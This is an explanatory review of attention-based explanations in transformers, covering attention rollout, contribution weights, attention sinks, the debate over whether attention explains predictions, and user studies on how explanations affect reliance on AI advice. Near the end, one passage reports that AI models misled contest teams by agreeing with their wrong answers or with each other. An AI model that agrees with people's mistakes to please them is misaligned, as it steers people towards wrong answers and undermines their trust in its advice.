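In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention weights with each word's effect on the output of a six-layer model that predicted whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. They measured these effects by replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these effects and the attention weights from the position the classifier read averaged 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other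 five.

### Combining heads and layers

The simplest way to summarise a layer is to average its heads' attention weights, which assumes that the heads matter equally. If one head gives a word a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, even if the second head's values are so small that it adds almost nothing to the layer's output.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, also combines layers. It averages the heads in each layer and then mixes the result equally with the identity matrix I, which represents each position keeping its own state:

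Â = 0.5 × (average attention) + 0.5 × I

Multiplying these matrices across layers gives the rollout. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this is the same as multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to a later state, then adding up the products for all the paths.

Suppose that in both layers of a small model, "it" gives a weight of 0.8 to "cat" and 0.2 to itself. Mixing with the identity matrix changes these weights to 0.4 and 0.6. After the same adjustment, "cat" keeps 0.8 of its own state in the first layer. Information from "cat" can reach the final state of "it" by moving to "it" in the first layer and staying there (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), or by staying at "cat" in the first layer and moving in the second (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32). These add up to a rollout of 0.56 for "cat", compared with 0.8 on the last layer's map.

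Rollout assumes that the residual path and the attention heads always contribute equally, that a token's weight measures how much information it passes on, and that the feed-forward layers change nothing important. Its values are also never negative, so it can't show contributions cancelling each other. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, which may differ from how the latent states change.

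On the verb task, rollout's correlation with the effects of replacing words reached 0.71 in the last layer, compared with 0.29 for the raw weights. It helped much less with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model tested on film reviews, for which the last layer's correlation with input gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout is biased towards early tokens in models where each position can draw only on earlier ones, as in most chatbots, because more positions have access to the early tokens.

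Averaging the heads first can hide a head with an unusual pattern. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, calculate a separate rollout for each head and keep only the weights well above that head's average. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this improved the insertion score from 0.848 to 0.867 and the deletion score from 0.345 to 0.323, small gains compared with the variation between images. The method multiplies each head's weights by those of the same-numbered head in the next layer, which is hard to justify because each layer combines the outputs of all its heads before passing them on.

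Gradient-weighted maps use the model's output to determine which attention weights count. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a chosen class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads. It then combines layers much as rollout does. The resulting map is specific to the chosen class, which gave such maps an advantage in the deletion tests on breast scans.

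The gradient also depends on the values. If the output of 0.48 in the earlier example were the class score, its gradients with respect to the two weights would be 0.1 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its gradient would give 0.08 and 0.4, exactly what each token contributed to the score. If the first value were −0.1, the product would be −0.08, which the method would replace with zero, so the map would not show that the first token lowered the score. Like gradient saliency maps, these maps can also miss saturated inputs.

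### Taking the values into account

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiply each attention weight by the length of the projected value vector, a method called value-weighted attention. They applied it to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but that token's projected value vectors are short. Across heads and passages, the separator's weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they tended to offset each other.

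BERT also gives common words less influence in this way. Rarer words tended to have longer projected values (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06), so the weights alone don't show this effect.

But length says nothing about direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much of the output each token supplies in the direction of the output itself. If α is the attention weight, v the projected value and o the output, a token's contribution weight is

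c = α × (length of v / length of o) × cos(o, v)

The cosine is 1 if the value points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. Contribution weights add up to 1 across tokens, and a negative one means that the token worked against the output. For the first token in the example, the three measures give these shares:

| Measure | First value is 0.1 | First value is −0.1 |
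|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 80% | 80% |
| Value-weighted attention | 17% | 17% |
| Contribution weight | 17% | −25% |

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that compares each value with the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so that a head with little influence gets little credit. They tested this version on the language models Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. As in the deletion tests on images, they ranked the tokens in each layer and set the projected values of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero. They then recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

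On a set of mathematics problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention and two versions of value-weighted attention for every model and every share of tokens removed. Raw attention did worst, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. However, the test suits the method because it removes the same projected values that contribution weights measure. A large contribution to one layer's output may also have little effect on the prediction, because later layers may not use it.

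The main test exempted from deletion certain tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning. When the researchers lifted this exemption, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that attention is wrong to rank these tokens as critical. But in their test, a ranking scores better when deleting its top tokens does more damage, so the result could equally mean that the tokens with the most attention were the ones the models needed most. The advantage of contribution weights is therefore clearest for tokens that carry the content of a text.

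### Attention sinks

The excluded tokens are called attention sinks. Nearly every position gives a sink a high weight, so it appears on a heatmap as a bright vertical stripe. In language models, the sink is usually the first token, often a marker that only indicates the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. In vision transformers, sinks are often patches of plain background.

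Softmax is the usual explanation for heavy attention to the first token. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token has anything useful to offer, so most of the weight goes to a token that adds little to the output. For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.98 to a first token whose value is 0, and a total of 0.02 to other tokens whose values are 2, its output is only 0.04, so the head has almost no effect.

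Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax models need attention sinks to do some tasks well. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Softmax weights must add up to 1, and the ordinary tokens can't all have values of zero because the model needs their content at the trigger. A one-layer model that does the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. A model with several layers must do this in at least one layer, at one or more non-trigger positions. If ReLU replaces softmax, the weights don't have to add up to 1, and a model can do the task without a sink.

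The task is artificial, but some real heads behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code but dormant on Wikipedia text.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token in Llama-3.1-8B received 70.8% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14.2% of the contribution. An attention map of this model therefore greatly exaggerates the first token's role, although 14.2% is still a large share for a token that carries almost no meaning.

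### What happens when researchers remove sinks

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) switched off individual heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and retested each model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a strong sink head, one that gave most of its attention to the first token, hardly changed the score. Removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered the score. The paper describes strong sink heads as dumping grounds for surplus attention.

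The researchers then removed many heads at once, starting with the strongest sinks. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight tasks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% for Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% for Qwen3-4B. But at 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU fell from 65.3% to 52.4%, and its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. A head can seem useless when it is removed alone because other heads do the same job, just as lowering one input of the max function changes nothing when both inputs are 1. So removing heads one at a time can't show that sink heads do nothing as a group.

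In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) tested models that generate images by gradually removing noise. At each step, they blocked all attention to the token that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer. Across 553 prompts, an automatic score for how well the images matched the prompts changed by −0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007.

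In a stricter test on 64 prompts, blocking the most-attended token in all the layer's heads changed the images about six times as much as blocking a random token. When Wu and Summa blocked the 10 or 50 most-attended tokens, a score trained to predict human preferences also fell more than when they blocked random tokens, though the match with the prompt stayed the same. The most-attended token was therefore unnecessary for matching the prompt, but it affected which of many suitable images the model produced.

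These tokens may differ from the sinks in language models. In the middle layer, the most-attended token received only about 9.5% of the attention and was almost never the first token. Nearly all of the most-attended tokens came from the text prompt. The study did not identify which words or markers they were, so some may have carried meaning.

Language models that revise their drafts, like DiffusionGemma, also seem to tolerate such changes. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the attention sinks in these models move from step to step and that blocking the main ones does little harm, whereas removing sinks from ordinary language models can badly damage performance.

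### Whether sinks are idle or active

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the first token contributes to the model's predictions. When they gradually shrank its values to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. The first token's values also tend to point slightly away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' values point slightly the same way as one another.

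The first token may cancel the combined effect of many small, unwanted weights. Suppose the other tokens have an average value of 1 and the first token has a value of −0.25. If the first token gets 80% of the attention, the output is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0. If it gets all the attention, the output is −0.25, so the output is closest to zero when some attention goes to other tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in the lengths of real outputs. The perplexity test is good evidence that the values matter, but it remains a hypothesis that they matter because they cancel noise.

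This is compatible with the results of Sok and colleagues, because a contribution that is negligible in one of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads could add up across 29 layers. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces how GPT-2 produces its sink but leaves open whether the sink is useful.

The best evidence that both views can be right comes from *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which reports two kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual length, so the heads added almost nothing. In deeper layers, many sinks had values of normal length, and the heads added nearly the same information to every position. The paper calls this second kind broadcasting. Both kinds produce the same bright stripe on an attention map, so readers can tell them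 apart only by checking the values.

Interventions on pretrained vision transformers confirmed the difference. Setting the value of a near-zero sink to exactly zero had little effect on the final latent states, while removing the value of a broadcasting sink changed them. Blocking attention to a near-zero sink, however, was disruptive. The head in the earlier example shows why. If the first token becomes unavailable, softmax transfers its 98% of the attention to the other tokens, and the output jumps from 0.04 to 2. An idle sink can therefore be essential because it keeps the head's output near zero. This may also be why removing a sink head from a language model is safer than removing the sink token.

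Changing a model's design can replace one kind of sink with the other. When Fesser and colleagues gave vision transformers a gate that lets each head reduce its own output, the near-zero sinks disappeared, but broadcasting sinks became more common.

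## Do attention weights explain predictions?

The arithmetic of one attention head shows how a heavily weighted word can contribute little to a prediction, but not how often this happens in trained models. Researchers began to test that in 2019, mostly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. These networks compute a latent state at each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the states, and the rest of the model turns that average into a prediction.

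### Two premises and two tests

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this on tasks that included rating film reviews, telling chronic from acute anaemia in hospital discharge notes, and answering questions about news articles.

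For the first premise, they compared each word's attention weight with its gradient, and with the change in output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. In the recurrent models, the mean correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks, and the correlation with deletion from 0.05 to 0.44. In simpler models that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

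Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent memory causes this gap, because the state at each word may already contain information from the whole text.

Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order in an importance ranking is arbitrary, which lowers any rank correlation. But this should have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion just as much, and on almost every task those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words, and they warn against treating gradients or deletion as the correct measure of importance.

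To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's latent states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste" and put the probability that the review was positive at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that probability by only 0.006. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They found a set that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts on every task. The main exception was the notes of patients whom the model classed as diabetic. These contained a few telltale words, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

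Alternatives are easy to find because different weights can produce the same score. If three words push a score towards 1, 2 and 3, putting all the weight on the second word gives 2, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. The two heatmaps would have no highlighted word in common. A typical film review in these experiments had 179 words, which allowed far more combinations.

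### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second, in which Jain and Wallace fitted new attention weights to each text separately. In a trained model, one component computes the weights from the text, and the rest of the model has learned to work with that component, so the weights cannot be replaced at will. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and did not show that any single model would produce their new weights.

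Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. In the max function example, either input was enough to produce the output, so an explanation that cites one doesn't refute an explanation that cites the other. Their third objection was that some tasks hardly need attention, so showing that the weights can be changed without harm on those tasks proves little.

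To check the third objection, the researchers trained models that had to give every word the same weight. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On two news-sorting tasks, equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so the researchers dropped both tasks. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

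Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on single sentences from film reviews. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes it less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for the same patients.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then designed a fairer adversarial test, training a whole second model to imitate the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. On all four remaining tasks, they found second models that matched the original's F1 score to within 0.01. The average distance between the two sets of weights was between 0.4 and 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. Two models can therefore make much the same predictions with quite different attention weights, although Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated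 how easy this is to achieve.

In the last test, the researchers checked whether the weights contain useful information. They trained a simple network that processed each word without access to its neighbours, and they fixed each word's weight in advance. These are the network's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
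|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. On the two film tasks, it performed worse with the adversarial weights than with no guidance. On anaemia, however, the adversarial weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to a few telltale words in the positive notes, which kept the adversary from moving as far from the original weights as it did on the other tasks. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the difference is small: the average distance was 0.58 on anaemia and more than 0.61 on the other tasks. Two very different sets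 of weights seem to have been equally informative on anaemia.

Attention weights can also guide the simple network well without faithfully explaining the recurrent model's predictions. If a doctor marked the telltale words in every note, for example, the marks would probably guide the simple network very well, but they would reveal nothing about how the recurrent model reached its predictions.

### What was a dispute about words

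The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers call any plausible account of a decision an explanation, even if it isn't accurate. Under that definition, the existence of alternatives is no objection to attention, and people would have to judge how plausible the maps are. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, which is a question about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the second premise is reasonable for that purpose. They also accept that their own results should worry anyone who hopes to find the one true explanation in attention weights.

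Much of the argument over whether an explanation has to be unique was therefore about the meaning of "explanation". Two other questions were factual. The first was whether a single model could make the same predictions with different attention weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary largely settled for these tasks. The second was how well the size of a weight predicts its effect. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested this by changing the attention weights in trained text classifiers. Larger weights tended to matter more, but gradients were often a better guide to which weights would change the prediction. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Bibal and colleagues (2022), who reviewed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?*, complained that the research communities involved hardly communicated.

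Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) tried to make attention more faithful through training. They traced part of the problem to recurrent networks whose latent states are nearly the same at every word. If three states push a score towards 1.9, 2 and 2.1, no choice of attention weights can move the result outside that range. The researchers changed the network and its training to keep the states distinct, and the attention weights then agreed better with gradients.

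Jain and Wallace suggested models that select a few words and predict from those alone, which is a stronger guarantee than a heatmap offers. But the component that selects the words processes the whole text, so its choice could pass on information about the discarded words, much as the shape of the holes revealed an image's class in the removal tests.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

People often treat a vision-language model's tight focus on the right object as a sign that they can trust its answer. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three small open models from 2023 and 2024. For each layer, they averaged the attention from the answer to every image patch. They then used entropy to measure how widely this attention was spread, and counted the separate regions that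 received the most.

Neither measure of sharpness predicted whether an answer was correct. Across 3,090 questions, the correlations were −0.012 for spread and 0.001 for the number of regions, and both 95% confidence intervals were within 0.05 of zero. The researchers also compared the AUCs of several signals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture.

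| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sharpness | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the latent state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The probe did far better than attention sharpness on all three models. It beat the model's own confidence less consistently, in 7 of 12 comparisons across four benchmarks, including POPE. On one set of general questions about pictures, PaliGemma's confidence had an AUC of 0.892, compared with 0.795 for the probe.

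Attention contains some information about whether an answer is correct. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 reached an AUC of 0.725, but it needed labelled examples and combined patterns not visible in a heatmap. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma concentrated its attention on a single region but wrongly answered no. The logit lens showed the correct answer growing stronger over the first ten layers before the wrong answer overtook it at layer 14.

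The sharpness of attention can be uninformative even if the attention itself is necessary. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Masking any 30% of an image might lower accuracy, so these drops show that attention weights identify the important patches only if masking random patches lowers accuracy less.

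These results are a good reason not to use sharpness as a warning of errors. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a faithful map of a wrong answer could be sharp. The probe doesn't explain the answers either. When the researchers switched off the five units it relied on most in LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on 200 questions fell by 2 points, or four answers. Switching off five random units changed nothing. The model therefore seems to make some use of those units, but the effect is far too small to account for the probe's success.

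*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, appeared in June, a month after the first. It uses the same 3,090 questions and reports the same correlations and masking results, so it isn't independent confirmation. The two papers report different AUCs for the probe on PaliGemma with a set of open-ended questions, 0.834 in May and 0.738 in June.

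### Attention around the relevant object

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, found a difference in attention between right and wrong answers. They compared 100 POPE questions answered correctly with 100 answered incorrectly. They linked two image patches whenever the attention weight from one to the other was at least 0.1, then calculated the share of links that touched the object in the question. This share averaged 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for wrong ones.

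Both findings can hold because Mann and colleagues measured how concentrated the attention was, while Xi and colleagues measured where it went. Suppose two maps each put 90% of the attention on a single patch, one on the dog and the other on the lawn. They are equally concentrated, but only the first focuses on the object the question is about. The two studies also examined different attention weights. Mann and colleagues used those between the answer and the image, and Xi and colleagues used those between patches of the image.

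Object size might explain some of the gap that Xi and colleagues found. If links joined patches at random, about 19% of them would touch an object that covered a tenth of the picture, but only 6% would touch one that covered 3%. Large objects are also easier to recognise, so correct answers could coincide with more links to the object even if those links played no part in the answers. Questions about objects missing from the picture have no relevant region, and the two groups may have contained different numbers of them. A comparison of objects of similar size would be more convincing.

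In another experiment, Xi and colleagues replaced the attention scores in selected layers and heads with random noise, a more drastic version of Jain and Wallace's shuffling. The effect depended heavily on which layers and heads they chose. LLaVA-OneVision normally scored 66.8% on a broad benchmark. It scored 67.8% with noise in a middle group of heads in layers 21 to 27, but 30.1% with noise in every head of those layers. For LLaVA-1.5, noise in layers 18 to 23 raised the score from 48.7% to 50.7%, while noise in layers 2 to 7 lowered it to 36.3%.

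The researchers chose their standard settings after comparing several on the same benchmark, so the small gains may be partly luck. The lack of harm is more informative because it shows that the model can do without some heads' attention patterns, at least when the other heads are intact. Yet a heatmap of those patterns would look as meaningful as any other.

### Choosing heads by their effect

*WISH*, a method published in November 2026, shows how much the choice of heads matters in newer models. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, explain individual words in the captions that vision-language models write. For each word, they estimate how much its score would fall if a head could no longer draw on certain image patches. If A is a patch's attention weight, G is the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and Ḡ is the head's average gradient weighted by attention,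 the estimate is

drop in score ≈ Σ A × (G − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ A)

where both sums cover the blocked patches. The division is there because softmax passes the blocked patches' share of attention to the remaining positions.

The earlier example of a single head shows how this differs from reading off the weights. Two tokens had attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and projected values of 0.1 and 2, which gave an output of 0.48. If that output is the score, the gradients are 0.1 and 2, and their weighted average is 0.48. For blocking the first token, the formula gives a drop of 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.48) / 0.2 = −1.52. The drop is negative because the score rises from 0.48 to 2 when the second token gets all the attention, so the token with 80% of the attention was lowering the score.

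Wahba and colleagues tested the method on six models, including Qwen3-VL, by blocking the selected heads' attention to the whole image and measuring how much the word's probability actually changed. Depending on the model, this cut the probability to 41–81% of its original value on one collection of photographs and to 17–59% on another. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

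The effect was on average at most 37% as large when the researchers instead chose the heads that gave the most attention to the image, or those whose attention fell mostly on the object that the word named, as outlined by people. The comparison favours *WISH* because it selects heads by an estimate of nearly the same quantity that the test measures. But the comparison also shows that a head can focus on the object that a word names and still have little influence on the word.

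Attention also seems to be more faithful in some models and settings than in others. Wahba and colleagues cite studies, among them *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which attention sometimes identified the image regions that a prediction needed and sometimes failed to reflect what the model relied on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that examining attention weights without intervening cannot establish causes. Before showing users an attention map, developers can block the heads behind it and check whether the answer changes.

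## Whether these tools help people judge a model

An explanation that passes such tests may still be of little use to its reader. People use explanations for at least three tasks: predicting what a model will do with a new input, noticing when an answer is wrong, and finding flaws, such as reliance on a spurious cue like the marker on the X-ray films.

A saliency map can faithfully show what a model relies on without helping people predict its output, tell whether it is right or notice its flaws. Suppose a model relies on a marker printed in the corner of some scans, and the map highlights that marker. Radiologists still wouldn't know what the model would do with a fainter marker. The map might look the same whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, and radiologists might dismiss the highlighted corner as a glitch unless they knew that only one ward prints the marker. An unfaithful map that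 highlighted the lesion would reassure them. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on spotting deceptive reviews in which highlighted words raised people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were random.

### Predicting what a model will do

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar images and the network's results on them, half of which were mistakes. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of those examples, made with LRP. Participants who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045). The difference amounts to less than one extra correct prediction out of 14, where random guessing would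 average seven.

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answered questions about pictures. They gave each of 280 online workers one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 pictures, 50 for practice and 50 for a test. Workers who had to guess the model's exact answer were right 21% of the time if they got no feedback during practice and 51% if they did. Attention maps, Grad-CAM maps and a bar chart of the model's confidence made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

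Feedback probably worked because it revealed the model's tendencies, such as often answering "no" to the question about rain whatever the picture showed. A map explains one answer at a time, so it can't easily reveal such a tendency. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps help people predict the moves of an agent playing Ms. Pacman. The researchers made the maps by hiding each object on the screen and measuring how much the agent's estimate of its future reward changed. Forty participants watched ten clips that stopped just before a turn, looked at either three saliency maps or the matching screenshots, and predicted which way the agent would go. The group with maps was right 58.0%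 of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

Results for some clips differed greatly from the averages. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, but 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would go down. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. The maps didn't clearly show what each object was, so people might do better with both displays.

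### Noticing when an answer is wrong

Other workers in the picture-question study guessed whether the model would answer correctly. Feedback raised their accuracy from about 63% to 76%, and the explanations again made no significant improvement. A small network trained on the same task reached 81% using all 1,000 of the model's output probabilities, but only 61% using the top five. The workers' bar chart showed only those five, so it probably contained little useful information about errors.

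Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Overall accuracy can hide both. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that in earlier studies where explanations helped, the AI alone would have outperformed the human and AI together. Anything that persuades people to copy such a model will raise their accuracy, even if it makes them worse at noticing its errors. In the paper's own experiments, explanations were no more helpful than displaying the AI's confidence.

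Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that adding an explanation to an AI's answer made students more confident but no more accurate. The 27 students worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel from eight options. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 in the same three rounds.

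A second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI's answers were right for six and wrong for four. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%). Those who saw the AI's probability for each option did so in 30 of 80 cases (37.5%).

The differences among the four groups with AI support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), though the gap between these two groups looks large. The two groups also saw answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, produced the probabilities. The measure also partly reflects skill at puzzles, because a student who noticed an error but then chose another wrong option counted as a failure. Overall accuracy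 ranged from 53.5% to 60.5% across the four groups, with no significant differences, compared with 24.6% for students working alone.

According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was called *The Persuasion Paradox* and concluded that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. The authors rightly dropped that claim in an August 2026 revision, especially since their third experiment points the other way. That experiment had 80 students answer ten logic questions from the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was again right on six.

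| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group that saw ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60%. The explanations consisted of a sentence or two about each of the four options, which students could compare with the passage. The AI's stated probabilities were less useful because they were often very high for wrong answers. Even the group with explanations left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

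### Showing people the model's confidence

A confidence score helps only if it is reasonably well calibrated. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, calibrated scores raised people's accuracy by 18 to 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while miscalibrated scores raised it by about 2. People tended to accept wrong recommendations that had high confidence scores and to reject correct ones that had low, miscalibrated scores.

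Text can convey confidence without a number. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when the explanations were longer. Matching the wording of the explanations to the model's own confidence reduced this overestimation.

Some interfaces show several possible answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it got right, but the 5.3-point gain on those it got wrong was not significant.

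Models can also mislead people by agreeing with them or with each other. In the question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice (under-reliance) and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time (over-reliance). Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when the AIs agreed with each other on a wrong answer.

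Making people more cautious doesn't necessarily help them judge a model. In a study of 400 participants, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of modifying a language model's advice. The modifications reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people tell when to rely on the model.

### Clinicians and patients

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar cases or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older vision-language model. The table shows how much accuracy changed after people saw the AI's advice. The last column is calculated from the other two.

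| Display | AI right | AI wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 63% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions, and the break-even point hardly moved. They seem mainly to have made people follow the AI more often, without helping them decide when to follow it. The overall gain of 7.7 points with written explanations therefore depended on the AI being right about 83% of the photographs. With an AI that was right half the time, the same responses would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

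The researchers also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph. The AI's prediction alone raised their accuracy by about 26 points and written explanations raised it by 18, but this difference wasn't significant. Wrong advice did the physicians almost no harm, but their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers to change. The better evidence that expertise protects people from wrong advice is that 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

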